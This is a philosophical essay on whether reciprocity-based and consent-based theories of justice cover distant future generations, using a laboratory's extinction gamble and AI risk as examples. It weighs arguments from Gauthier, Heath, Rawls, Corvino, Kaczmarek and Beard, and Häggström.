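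The owners also deal with each other repeatedly. If one cheats this month, the other can pollute next month, and this threat may keep both honest. B cannot punish A, because if it overpollutes in retaliation, it takes 5 units from C and nothing from A. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lack of sanctions is usually a practical obstacle that people can overcome by setting up a court or a regulator. Gardiner thinks the obstacle is deeper here because the parties never coexist. Separate countries could in principle unite under one government, but separate generations can at best act as if they were united. A could leave B a constitution that forbids pollution, but B could repeal it, and B has no way to bind A.

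Each later generation has as little to gain by holding back as A had, even if an earlier generation has held back. By the time its turn comes, its predecessors have already acted, and nothing it does can change whether they held back.

Gauthier called his solution to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, because she does better with them than among people who all cheat. Joseph Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, published in 1997, reports an argument by Kevin Sauvé that this solution does not carry over to generations. The table suggests why. B would promise restraint in exchange for A's, but A has finished polluting by the time B can promise anything. Gardiner's *A Contract on Future Generations?* ends with a choice between rethinking mainstream contract theory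 and devising a new theory specifically for generations.

### What later people could threaten

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius writes in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) that the main attraction of contractarianism is that it can answer a sceptic who asks why she should be moral. It can tell her that morality is good for her. But the living gain nothing by saving for people who cannot threaten them, so the contractarian seems to have no answer when the sceptic asks why she should leave anything for people living in 2500.

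Gauthier and Heath reply that real generations overlap, so the young can refuse to cooperate with the old, and the fear of refusal passes back from later generations to earlier ones. Arrhenius tests how much such a threat could achieve. In his example, four people of different ages farm a cornfield together in each twenty-year period. Someone who cooperates until her last period, then cheats when nobody can punish her, collects 27 units over her life. Without cooperation, each person gets 3 units per period, or 12 over a lifetime.

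Suppose the present farmers use a fertiliser that raises their return on cooperation by half but makes the soil useless for a single period some decades later. A woman who joins the farm just before that period will collect 22 units instead of 27. She has good reason to be angry, but if she refuses to cooperate and the others respond by refusing too, she will end up with 14. Her elders know this, so neither they nor the farmers who used the fertiliser need to fear her refusal.

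In another version, the fertiliser permanently reduces the return on cooperation to slightly more than the 3 units each person could get without cooperating. Later people still cooperate, because they would get less by refusing. The fertiliser might also ruin the fish and game that people could live on without farming, so that each person gets 1 unit per period by cooperating and nothing otherwise. Later people would then have to cooperate to survive. Their ancestors would have left them much poorer than people who never cooperated used to be, and less able to protest.

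The threat works best against what Arrhenius calls a "doomsday" policy, one that makes all later cooperation pointless. The last people to farm before the doomsday have nothing to lose by refusing to cooperate, and Heath argues that their refusal would undo cooperation among all the generations before them. He recognised that this argument does not rule out inefficient arrangements, which could be changed to benefit somebody without making anyone worse off. He proposed choosing the arrangement that the generations would agree to in a hypothetical bargain that shares the surplus roughly equally.

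Arrhenius finds this odd for two reasons. First, earlier generations have no reason to expect later ones to reject a bad arrangement when rejecting it would leave them even worse off. Second, if an imagined fair bargain settles what people owe, the theory no longer rests on self-interest and so has lost its answer to the sceptic. He concludes that intergenerational justice remains an embarrassment for contractarians. He says a contract between people who do not care about one another may suit informed, competent adults, but is a bizarre way to think about children and the unborn, with whom our only relation is one-sided benevolence.

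### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept that justice does not extend to distant generations and base our duties to them on benevolence. Hume similarly held that we would owe humane treatment, but not justice, to creatures too weak to resist us. If, as Hubin thinks, duties of beneficence generally give way to duties of justice, then justice to people alive now will generally take priority over the claims of people living in 2500 when the two conflict. People also do not usually think that a bystander may use force to prevent a failure of generosity, or that the state may punish one.

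Hubin looks for a middle position. He doubts that anyone can owe an obligation to a person who does not exist, but thinks people can have duties of justice *with regard to* future generations. Similarly, he says, readers have a duty to interpret dead authors fairly but don't owe it to them. Duties with regard to future generations could rest on the interests of the living. Most parents see their children's well-being as essential to their own, so even self-interested people would agree to rules that protect the next generation.

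A mutual-advantage theorist can use the same idea without claiming any duty to the people protected. If enough of a town's residents love an old oak, they can bargain for a rule against cutting it down, though the oak is not a party to the bargain. The rule lasts as long as they love the tree. Hubin accepts the equivalent for people, saying that if human beings had no concern for the next generation, they would have no duty of justice with regard to it. Parents' concern for their children is dependable, but few people feel much for descendants fifteen generations away.

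### Buchanan's objection

Other philosophers take the conclusion as evidence that the theory is false. Allen Buchanan (1990), in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*, contrasts two accounts of what gives a person a claim to social resources. On theories of justice as reciprocity, people have a claim only if they contribute, or at least can contribute, to the cooperative surplus. On subject-centred theories, their claim rests on features of their own, such as their needs or capacities, regardless of how useful they are to others.

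Buchanan objects that justice as reciprocity leaves out people whose disabilities are too severe for them to contribute. On this view, a man who needs constant care and will never be able to work has no claim of justice against his lifelong neighbours. Gauthier conceded that such people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

The difficulty also arises for Rawls. *Citizenship ability and contribution* explains that Rawls builds his theory around citizens who make productive contributions and assumes that everyone's capacities lie within the normal range. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* rejects the idea that leaving out severe disability is a marginal defect in social contract theory, affecting only a few people.

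One defence is that the contract is purely hypothetical. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that Gauthier and other modern contractarians rely on such an agreement, so nobody is left out merely because they cannot express consent. That includes people living in 2500. But a hypothetical bargainer still needs a reason to include them, and a self-interested one has none.

Cai (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, thinks the apparent exclusion of disabled people comes from confusing two roles that reciprocity plays. Someone could hold, for instance, that reciprocity determines how people who work together should share what they produce, without holding that it determines who has any claims. A follower of Rawls might accept this, but it doesn't help Gauthier, who has to show that every duty benefits the person who bears it.

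Buchanan also observes that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A man who cannot read is at a great disadvantage in an office but at none in a village where nobody reads. Many disabled people could therefore contribute if others changed the arrangements, and it is reasonable to ask whether justice requires this. No such change would let the people of 2500 contribute to anyone alive now. They are also worse placed than the man who needs constant care, because he may have relatives who will bargain for him.

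Buchanan's objection, if correct, defeats one argument for excluding future people, but it doesn't show that they have claims of justice. If the man has a claim of justice although he can contribute nothing, then being unable to contribute does not by itself deprive anyone of such claims, and the first premise of the exclusion argument is false. There may be other reasons to leave future people out, such as the fact that they do not exist.

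A determined contractarian can reply that Buchanan has only appealed to a moral conviction, and that the theory was meant for people who doubt such convictions. That reply is consistent, but if justice covers only what self-interested people would agree to, showing that an act is not unjust does not show that it is permissible.

### A risk that falls only on distant people

The laboratory's project, as described earlier, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Suppose an engineer removes that risk by changing the design. The new version is harmless for centuries but has an even chance of killing everyone alive in 2510. Everyone now living is safer with the new design. On a mutual-advantage theory, the change does nobody an injustice, and people who objected to the original design for their own safety should welcome it. On Fletcher's test, the laboratory has replaced a small nonreciprocal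 risk with an enormous one.

In the theory, only the concern that living people happen to feel for those alive in 2510 counts against the new design. If they care enough, they may bargain for a safer design, as the residents bargained for their oak. Otherwise, it makes no difference whether the chance of disaster in 2510 is one in two or a certainty.

Many people who worry about extinction from AI expect any disaster to come within the lifetimes of people now living, who can vote for restrictions, refuse to work for the developers or stop buying from them. A mutual-advantage theorist can therefore hold that developers owe those people a good deal. But only the lives and gains of the living count in the bargain. If everyone alive accepted the laboratory's original risk in return for new medicines, then on this theory no one could call it unjust, and the number of people who might have lived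 afterwards would be irrelevant.

It is harder to say whether mutual-advantage theories cover a girl born next year. If the project kills nobody, she will grow up among the project's staff and may work for them or campaign to have them prosecuted, so they have some reason to consider her interests. But she can hold the risk against them only if the disaster never happens. If it happens when she is six, she will die before she has anything to offer them or withhold from them.

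## Attempts to extend reciprocity to later generations

If the laboratory's project kills nobody, the girl born next year will be about fifty when its younger staff grow frail. They will need people of her age to nurse them and pay for their pensions, and she will be wondering who will do the same for her. Some philosophers hope to extend reciprocity to the people of 2500 through a long chain of overlapping generations like these. Others argue that the living owe a debt to the past which they can repay only to the future, or that each generation should follow the rule it would have wanted earlier ones to follow. More recently, some have proposed that people not yet born already benefit the living, simply because the living expect them to exist.

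### Chains of overlapping generations

Gauthier thought an agreement could extend to people who never meet, so long as each generation deals with the next. Arrhenius illustrates this with a family. You can spend £10,000 or set it aside for a nephew who will not be born until after your death. Your daughter knows that if he gets nothing, she will have to rely on her own savings in old age. So unless you set the money aside, she will keep hers and not pay for your care. If that care would have cost you more than £10,000, you lose by spending the money, so the nephew can in a sense punish you even though you are never alive at the same time.

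Arrhenius complains that Gauthier's own account lacks rigour. Heath restated it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in 2013 applied the idea to pensions. Corvino (2023) summarises the reasoning in *Why we need future generations*. Workers support retired people, who can no longer do much for them, because the workers will also retire and need the next generation to pay. If they stopped, the next generation would have no reason to support people who had cheated their own elders, and would start to doubt that anyone would support it either. This exchange is only one part of an ordinary pension. Members also pool the risks of living a long time and of bad investments, but essentially with people of their own generation, as Heath (2025) notes in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*.

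Suppose that each generation, when young, gives up 1 unit to care for its elders, and that the care is worth 3 units to them, because a frail person gains more from a hot meal than an able person loses by providing it. A generation that refuses to contribute gets no care when it is old. If *p* is the chance that the next generation exists and contributes, contributing is worthwhile when 3*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above one third. The next table assumes that successors always contribute if they exist, so only extinction can prevent them from doing so.

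| Chance that humanity ends before the payers grow old | Expected value of the care they receive | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.997 | 1.997 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 in 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The chain depends on nobody knowing which generation will be last, because that knowledge would set off the unravelling that Heath predicted before a doomsday. Each generation has a reason to contribute as long as every generation thinks it likely enough that another will follow.

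The living generation receives the same 3 units whether humanity lasts for one more generation afterwards or ten thousand. If ten thousand later generations gained 2 units each, they would gain 20,000 in total, but the living would still receive only 3. Later generations matter to the living only because the next one will not contribute unless it expects to receive a contribution in turn. They affect *p* but add nothing to the 3 units the living stand to lose.

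The laboratory's one-in-a-thousand risk lowers the expected value of care by 0.003 units. Leaving aside the danger to their own lives, the living would gain overall if the project brought them benefits worth 0.01 units each. The risk would not lead anybody to stop contributing, since it would have to exceed two in three to do that. The chain gives the living only a weak reason to want successors, and that reason does not grow with the number of people who might follow.

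It also depends on the size of each generation. If the next generation is half as large and each worker still provides care worth 3 units, the average retired person gets 1.5, and providing care is worthwhile only if *p* is above two thirds. If the next generation is a third as large, the average is 1 and nobody can gain by providing care. Corvino makes a similar point about countries with falling birth rates, where a large generation might do better to drop its pension promises and save for itself.

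In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile and Sacconi (2026) introduce a set of papers in the journal *Global Policy* that reconsider reciprocity in light of such changes. They report that Gosseries would look at what people born in the same period give and receive over their whole lives, instead of looking for reciprocity between the young and the old. Elisabetta Galeotti thinks unstable populations make exchange unworkable as a standard. She would guarantee people enough at each stage of life, with more generous support for the young because early deprivation has lasting effects. Both proposals aim at fairness among people whose lives overlap, and neither would help the people of 2500.

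### Harms that skip generations

Suppose the living bury toxic waste in drums that will leak after 300 years. Proper disposal would have cost them 1 unit. For about ten generations nothing happens, and everyone goes on caring for their elders. When the drums leak, the elders who need the victims' care are not the people who buried the waste. Refusing to look after them would only hurt the victims further, as it would have hurt the later farmers in Arrhenius's fertiliser example.

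A defender of the chain can reply that the complaint can be made before the leak. The tenth generation could refuse to care for the ninth unless the ninth had repaired the drums. The ninth, foreseeing this, could make the same demand of the eighth, and so on back to the people burying the waste. But each demand needs a credible threat behind it, and the people who will suffer from the leak have the least to gain by carrying out theirs. The demand also becomes less likely to get through with each step. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of passing it back to its predecessors, the chance that it gets through ten steps is about 35 percent. Gardiner concludes in *A Contract on Future Generations?* that the chains Gauthier and Rawls proposed have so far been inadequate.

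A disaster that kills everyone alive within the next few decades does not raise the problem of delayed harm, because the living are among the victims. They would lose the rest of their lives and the care they were expecting, and they can vote or go on strike before it happens. The links between generations contribute almost nothing to this result, since each living person would have the same reason to object if nobody had children.

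The links do matter for somebody who would not live to see the disaster. Suppose a woman is eighty and a disaster might happen in forty years. A nurse who is thirty today would by then be seventy and in need of care. If he came to think nobody would look after him, he would have less reason to pay for her pension now. With the figures above, she could lose only if people his age put the risk of disaster at more than two in three.

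The engineer's design, which would be harmless until 2510, when it might kill everyone, is like the buried waste. Nobody alive in the next few centuries would lose anything, so nobody would have a reason to pass a complaint back. Heath argues that cooperation unravels before a known doomsday, but this argument has little force when the chance of doomsday is even, because an even chance of a return is still above the one-third threshold.

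### Repaying the past

The chains described so far run from younger people to their elders. Gosseries (2015), in *Teorías de la justicia intergeneracional. Una sinopsis*, calls this ascending reciprocity and distinguishes it from descending reciprocity. In the latter, the present generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and it must pass on at least as much capital as it inherited. He uses "capital" broadly to include technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment.

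The living can repay what they received from earlier generations by benefiting later ones. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which someone repays a benefit by helping a third party. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, Matthias Fritsch argues that the idea combines well with concern for the recipients' well-being, since the return goes to people who had no part in the original gift. Indirect reciprocity also avoids the main difficulty in the exclusion argument, because future people don't have to do anything for the living, who have already had their benefit.

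Gosseries raises the puzzle of the first generation, which received nothing and so seems to owe nothing. On this theory, it is hard to say why it would have been wrong for that generation to waste half of what it found. The first generation may be hypothetical, but every generation is the first to have the things it discovers or invents. People who developed a new antibiotic did not inherit it, so descending reciprocity alone doesn't explain why they should keep it effective for their grandchildren. The laboratory could make the same argument about whatever its project produces, but not about an inhabited world, which its staff inherited.

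It is less clear that anybody *gave* them that world. Corvino observes that people mostly built railways because they wanted to travel, and later generations inherited the railways because they outlasted their builders. Moreover, for most of history nobody could have ended humanity, so not doing so was not an act of generosity. The Cold War provides better examples. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, mention the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders and so averted the firing of nuclear weapons during false alarms.

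Even a real gift may not create a debt. Corvino imagines that you accept an invitation to lunch and mean to return it, but your host then has to flee the city for good. He doubts that you now owe lunch to a stranger picked at random. Gosseries reports a reply on behalf of indirect reciprocity, that the wrong is free riding across generations. This seems right about some cases. If every generation in a village has done its share of repairs to the sea wall for two centuries, people who shelter behind it all their lives and let it crumble have taken advantage of others. The lunch is different because it was not part of a continuing practice to which each guest had to contribute. How far the argument applies depends on which inherited goods are like the sea wall.

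Another problem is that what a generation owes depends on what it inherited. If one generation inherits 100 and passes on 50, it has failed in its duty, but its successor need pass on only 50. Corvino objects that a generation left with a ruined climate would then have no duty to do more about it than its predecessors did. And if the duty to the next generation comes from a debt to earlier ones, the living must be able to owe things to the dead. Gosseries thinks this makes sense only if the dead exist in some morally relevant way, which many people deny. He doubts that a liberal state, which is supposed to stay neutral on such questions, can base its policies on that belief.

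Suppose the living inherited 100, and the laboratory's project has 999 chances in 1,000 of letting them pass on 120 and one chance of killing everyone. On average they pass on 119.88. A rule to pass on at least as much as one received does not settle whether doing so on average is enough. It is also not obvious that extinction breaks the rule. If your aunt leaves you a house on the understanding that you will leave it to your children, you do not wrong her by having none. A follower of descending reciprocity who wants to condemn extinction has to add a duty to make sure there are heirs, and having received a benefit does not seem to establish that duty by itself.

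### Sacrifices made for posterity

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that letting humanity die out would wrong the dead, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many earlier people gave up lives, limbs and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument responds to the view that extinction by universal agreement would wrong nobody, because the living would have consented and the people who might have been born would never exist to complain.

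Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a man named Jeff, who needs a liver transplant through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, donates part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people think Jeff owed it to Michael to make better use of the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise this into the Unfinished Business Account. If someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably expecting it to enable another person to achieve a greater good, that person wrongs her by failing to pursue that good. This account answers the lunch objection in some cases, because the debt comes from the size and purpose of the sacrifice, not merely from receiving a present.

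Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that the living can betray the trust of people with whom they never made an agreement. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars hoping they would set up a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, she thinks they would not have betrayed her trust.

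Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified in doing so. Giving up the kitchen could be a considerable sacrifice, and nobody has to sacrifice more for a benefactor than she sacrificed for them. They also reject any sharp line between sacrifices that were worthwhile and those that were not. Jeff's four extra months had some value, though thirty sober years would have had more. The reason to prevent extinction is therefore one consideration among several. Its strength depends on how much survival would add to the worth of past sacrifices and on how much the living would have to sacrifice for it.

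Finneron-Burns's other objection is that the argument seems to assume that being brought into existence can benefit someone, since the good that extinction prevents consists largely of good lives that people would have had. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but think they need only a modest version. They claim that such lives would be good for the people who had them, and that losing them makes earlier sacrifices less worthwhile, but not that anyone wrongs never-born people by failing to create them. They add that many people now alive are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war, even though many of them would otherwise never have been born and so would not have been worse off.

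The argument still requires that one can wrong the dead. Its supporters could appeal to posthumous interests, which events after a person's death can serve or damage. Corvino gives the example of a film director who longs all her life for critical recognition and gets it only after she has died. Some philosophers would say her life went better as a result. But they must then reject the view that only a person's experiences can make her life better or worse. Corvino also suspects that few people have strong interests in what happens long after they die.

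If the argument succeeds, it has an advantage over Heath's chain because it gives weight to the number of later generations. Centuries of good lives would make a past sacrifice more worthwhile than a single generation would. Yet the argument doesn't clearly forbid the laboratory's gamble. Someone who risked her health to help eradicate smallpox might have hoped for the very medicines the project promises, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the project would carry her work further. For a patient who will die without those medicines, giving up the project could be a greater sacrifice than most earlier people made for him, and Kaczmarek and Beard's limits would then release him from the duty. The account is much stronger against people who let humanity end for no good reason, as Jeff let his transplant go to waste.

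### The just savings principle

Rawls wanted a rule that, unlike descending reciprocity, did not make each generation's duty depend on what it happened to receive. Gosseries describes Rawls's principle of just savings as having two phases. In the first, each generation must save until society is rich enough to keep just institutions stable. In the second, saving is optional, and a generation may pass on less than it inherited as long as its successors do not fall below that level.

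Rawls at first assumed that the people in his thought experiment care about the next generation. Gentile and Sacconi recall the political philosopher Brian Barry's objection that a principle of justice could not plausibly rest on parents' natural feelings. In his later work Rawls dropped the assumption and had each generation choose the savings principle it would want earlier generations to have followed, a revision the philosopher Jane English had proposed in 1977.

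Suppose that when one generation saves 10 units, the next receives 15. Under a rule that everyone saves 10, every generation except the first gains 5. Someone who does not know which generation she belongs to would want her predecessors to have followed the rule, and she cannot fairly want this without accepting the rule for herself. The first generation loses 10, but nobody choosing the rule knows whether she belongs to it. The revised principle therefore covers the first generation, which descending reciprocity left out. It also covers a generation whose predecessors wasted everything, because its duty depends on what it would have wanted them to do, regardless of what they did.

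The philosopher David Heyd objects that if a generation ignores the principle, no later one can correct this. According to Gentile and Sacconi, he concludes that duties to future people cannot rest on reciprocity and falls back on solidarity, which is weaker because it depends on how far people identify with those who come after them. A rule can be fair even when nobody can enforce it, as a follower of Rawls might reply, but its fairness then rests on an impartial choice of rules and has little to do with reciprocity. Brandstedt's *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016) also starts from the difficulty that reciprocity seems not to apply between generations that never overlap, and in response reinterprets and further develops Rawls's theory.

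English's revision gives a strange result when the rule is about gambling with extinction. Suppose the choosers consider a rule that lets each generation take a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction in return for large gains, such as new medicines. Each chooser asks whether she would want earlier generations to have followed it. Because she exists, their gambles cannot have killed everyone, so she considers the rule only from the position of someone who receives the gains. After a hundred such gambles there would be almost a 10 percent chance that humanity had already ended, but the people who would have lived after that are not among the choosers.

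She would still have a reason to reject the rule, because her own generation's gamble might fail, or someone else's might fail while she is a child. The principle can therefore protect people who are alive at the time of a disaster, but it cannot easily protect people who are never born. Heyd reads Rawls's theory of justice as assuming that there will be people in the future. On that reading, the theory covers how to treat successors without requiring that there be any. Including people who might never exist among the choosers would probably change the result, but it would assume that such people have a claim.

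Christie Hartley's is one of two *Global Policy* papers on generations that never meet. She uses a different idea of reciprocity, which Gentile and Sacconi call noncomparative because it does not measure what each party gives and gets. On her view, citizens of a liberal democracy owe one another respect as free and equal people. They see the community they are building as one that later people will inherit, and recognise that those people will have the same moral standing as themselves. Someone who ignores how present policy affects later people therefore fails to honour a commitment to fellow citizens. Hartley thus bases duties to the future on what living people owe each other, without requiring any exchange with the unborn.

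The idea of a shared project bears on extinction in a way that the savings principle does not. If the laboratory's staff and other citizens share a project that they all expect their successors to continue, then the staff could wrong the other citizens by risking its survival, even if they wrong nobody in 2500. The strength of this complaint depends on what the project requires. Citizens who treated one another with respect until the last of them died would have fulfilled part of it, and Hartley's opponents could ask why it also needs to continue.

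Tiziana Andina doubts that reciprocity can extend to later generations. In her view it belongs among contemporaries, and later generations cannot take part in the acts that affect them. She replaces reciprocity with what she calls vertical justice, which treats past, present and future people as members of one political community extended in time. Future members cannot act, but the living can use those members' position as a standard for judging what they do now. Her proposal would include anyone alive in 2500.

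### Needing successors

Corvino argues that the living benefit economically from expecting future people to exist, so he rejects the premise that future people can do nothing for the living. Companies invest in research partly because they hope to sell the results to customers not yet born. Investors buy shares in struggling firms because they expect the firms to grow for decades. Governments borrow because there will be taxpayers to take over the debt, and they can justify public works by the benefits to later users.

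Corvino's best example is the Channel Tunnel. Building it between 1988 and 1994 employed more than 15,000 workers and cost £9.5 billion, four-fifths of it borrowed. The company that runs it, founded in 1986, paid its first dividend in 2009. Lenders put up the money because the company had the right to run the tunnel for 55 years, later extended to 99, and so could expect many passengers who had not yet been born. Corvino says that, in a sense, these passengers paid the workers in advance.

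To show that people who never overlap with us matter as well, he supposes astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, middle-aged people could hardly borrow, and would have little reason to honour the debts of earlier generations. Somebody thinking of buying a long-term bond in 2040 would foresee this and spend the money instead. The news would thus affect people who expected to die long before 2100. The chain is similar to Heath's, but with investments in place of pensions.

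Corvino concludes that self-interested people should make sure their successors are well enough off to carry on what the living have begun, a principle he calls transgenerational sufficiency. It holds only while the living gain more from it than they give up. He thinks it easily meets this condition for climate change. Even half a degree of extra warming would make later people poorer, and because nobody can tell which long-term projects they would then abandon, every such project would be in doubt.

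Corvino offers the economic argument as an alternative to one about meaning and value from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live out a normal life but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another version, everyone becomes infertile, but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that many activities would lose their point. Cancer researchers would see no reason to start work that takes fifty years, writers would lose their future readers, and even games and music might give less pleasure. If he is right, much of the value of what people do now depends on those who will come after them. He thinks this gives the living reasons of reciprocity to take later people's interests seriously.

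Corvino accepts part of this but thinks Scheffler exaggerates the effect on motives. He imagines that aliens have secretly made humanity infertile and have told only one cancer researcher, who must keep quiet for a year. She knows her work will never cure anyone, but she still has her salary, interesting problems and her colleagues' respect, and Corvino thinks these could be enough to keep her going. When the news gets out, her funders withdraw, since money that nobody will inherit is better spent at once, and other people come to see her work as a selfish hobby. She stops only then. Corvino infers that living people need successors more for the economy than for the meaning of their work.

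The example may show less than he hopes. It describes what one person might do while everyone around her still believes in the future, and a whole society's sense of purpose probably depends on more than the salary and standing that might keep one researcher working. It also measures value by whether people keep working, but someone who carries on with her job for the money may still have lost most of what she cared about in it.

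Matthew Wiseman's reply to Corvino, *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity* (2025), raises a more basic objection that applies to both versions. Wiseman argues that the relation Corvino describes is not the one that theories of justice as reciprocity require, whether they rest on self-interested bargaining or on fair terms of cooperation. He also argues that neither kind of theory would endorse transgenerational sufficiency in a contract between generations. He extends these objections to every view on which future people benefit people alive now, which would include a theory of reciprocity built on Scheffler's ideas.

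The Channel Tunnel illustrates the difficulty. In 1986 the company benefited from its lenders' belief that there would be passengers in 2040. Even if the lenders had been wrong, the workers would still have had their wages. The future passengers did nothing to produce the belief and could not have withdrawn it in protest at how earlier people treated them. Corvino grants that the unborn cannot refuse an offer, but replies that if the living leave them too little, the living can no longer expect them to carry on as many projects, and so lose some of the benefit. That gives the living a prudential reason to leave them enough, as a farmer has reason to look after his soil. It is harder to see why it is also a reason of justice towards later generations.

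Corvino's argument is strongest against an extinction that people see coming, such as the exploding sun or universal infertility. A laboratory accident would come with little or no warning, so banks would keep lending and researchers would keep looking for cures until the day it happened, confident that others would come after them. The living would have a much better reason to object to losing their own lives than to any economic effect. On the economic argument alone, the laboratory would also do better to keep its estimate of one in a thousand secret, since publishing it might worry investors a little.

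Scheffler's argument does better here because he thinks people value the future of humanity for reasons of love and of concern for the things they value, as well as for what they get out of it. A composer who wants people to be singing in 2500 has a reason to oppose the gamble whether or not she ever hears about it. That reason covers never-born people too, since they are the singers she has in mind. But it depends on her attachment, and would disappear if the living stopped caring whether anybody sang in 2500.

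## Consent on behalf of people not yet born

Consent can make a risk acceptable even without reciprocity. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest exposes the patient to a risk of death, and the patient poses no such risk to the surgeon. The risk is nonreciprocal on Fletcher's test, yet few people would call it unfair if the patient understood the danger and agreed to it.

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has just begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver at least asked. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who has asked few or none of the other eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

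### The veto problem

In medicine, consent includes the power to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient with no expertise can veto some treatments against the advice of many doctors. His refusal usually does little harm to other people, since the surgeon can operate on somebody else. The laboratory cannot leave out the people who refuse, because if its project endangers anyone, it endangers everyone.

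Some writers want to extend the requirement anyway. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Wigley and Shrader-Frechette argued in 1996 that a hazardous facility is sited fairly only if the people affected consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that if every risk needed such agreement, people would block one another's driving and coal fires, a result he calls "a society of stalemates". If one person in a million worldwide objected to the laboratory's project, it would face 8,000 vetoes.

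Häggström applies a later argument of Hansson's to AI. If everyone had a veto, projects that affect many people could not go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. If people have anything less than a veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and some of them then bear a risk they never agreed to.

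The stalemate is less worrying if the veto covers only extinction-level risks. Everyday life in a town involves thousands of small risks, but hardly any projects could kill everyone, so people could block all of those projects and still drive to work. The veto would still need a probability threshold because, as Häggström says, even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. One person's refusal could also deprive millions of patients of a cure.

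Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit decisions on this scale. He still wants AI companies to get collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

Collective consent is weaker than a patient's consent. If 70 percent of voters accept the project, the other 30 percent have still refused, and people not yet born have had no vote. People who lose a vote often have reason to accept the result because they expect to win others, which is a kind of reciprocity. That reason is much weaker when losing could mean there are no later votes.

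### What future people would agree to

One substitute for actual consent is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if someone could ask them. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious stranger, because they can safely assume that he wants to live.

Such assumptions are harder to make about people in 2500. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, argues that the living know little about the interests of distant generations, mainly because nobody can foresee what technology they will have. The exception is their bodily needs, such as food, water, air and sleep, which will probably be much like ours. We can therefore assume that they would refuse to have their rivers poisoned, but we cannot tell how much danger they would accept in return for new medicines.

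Knowing their interests would not settle the matter either, because people with the same interests may treat risk differently. Suppose a typical life is worth 50 units without the laboratory's project and 60 if the project succeeds, and that death counts as 0. In a thought experiment like Rawls's, the economist John Harsanyi had the choosers maximise their expected well-being. They would accept the project, which offers an average of 59.94. Rawls had the choosers pick the arrangement whose worst position is best. They would reject the project, since its worst result is 0 and the worst result without it is 50. If some patients will die without the new medicines, the worst result is 0 in both cases and Rawls's rule does not favour either option.

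Hansson says that nobody has shown how people who follow different rules for risk could reach agreement. If they agree only because they all follow the same rule, the rule has settled the question and the imagined agreement adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that these thought experiments are about not knowing who one will be, which is very different from not knowing whether a machine will fail.

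### Trustees and commissioners

Someone alive now could instead speak for future people. Ekeli considers a forum in which scientists and everyone affected by a risk would decide whether the risk is reasonable. He thinks the procedure is just only if it includes future people, who would need representatives. But he asks who should choose these representatives and which generation they should put first. He quotes legal scholar Christopher Stone's example in which unrestricted burning of fossil fuels benefits the next several generations but, after perhaps 200 years, terribly harms the people alive then. A guardian for "the future" could not serve both groups.

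Guardians would disagree in the same way about the engineer's new design, which is harmless until 2510. A guardian for the girl should welcome it, because it removes the danger to her and may still give her the medicines, but a guardian for people alive in 2510 should do everything possible to stop it.

A guardian's consent counts only if the risk is reasonable from the child's point of view. Parents can consent to a risky operation that their daughter needs, but not to the sale of her kidney to pay off their debts. Most of the justification therefore comes from the child's interests, though an independent guardian can still check whether anyone has considered them. Such a guardian is hard to find, since anyone who represents the girl before her birth is alive now and may want the medicines too.

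Some governments have created offices to represent the interests of future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 set up a commissioner who advises public bodies, reviews how far they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. The commissioner cannot forbid a project. From 2008, Hungary had a parliamentary commissioner for future generations who could investigate complaints about environmental damage and intervene in court cases. In 2012 Hungary merged the office into that of its general ombudsman, and the commissioner became a deputy ombudsman.

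Consent means little from someone who has no power to refuse, so the Welsh commissioner is better described as an adviser than as a trustee who consents for the unborn. A parliament could give a trustee a veto over extinction-level risks, which would avoid the problem of giving eight billion people separate vetoes. But a later parliament could remove that veto, just as Hungary ended its separate office, and the unborn people it protected could not object.

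### Approval given afterwards

Perhaps future people could judge the decision later. If the project succeeds and someone asks the people of 2500 whether they are glad the laboratory went ahead, they will probably say yes.

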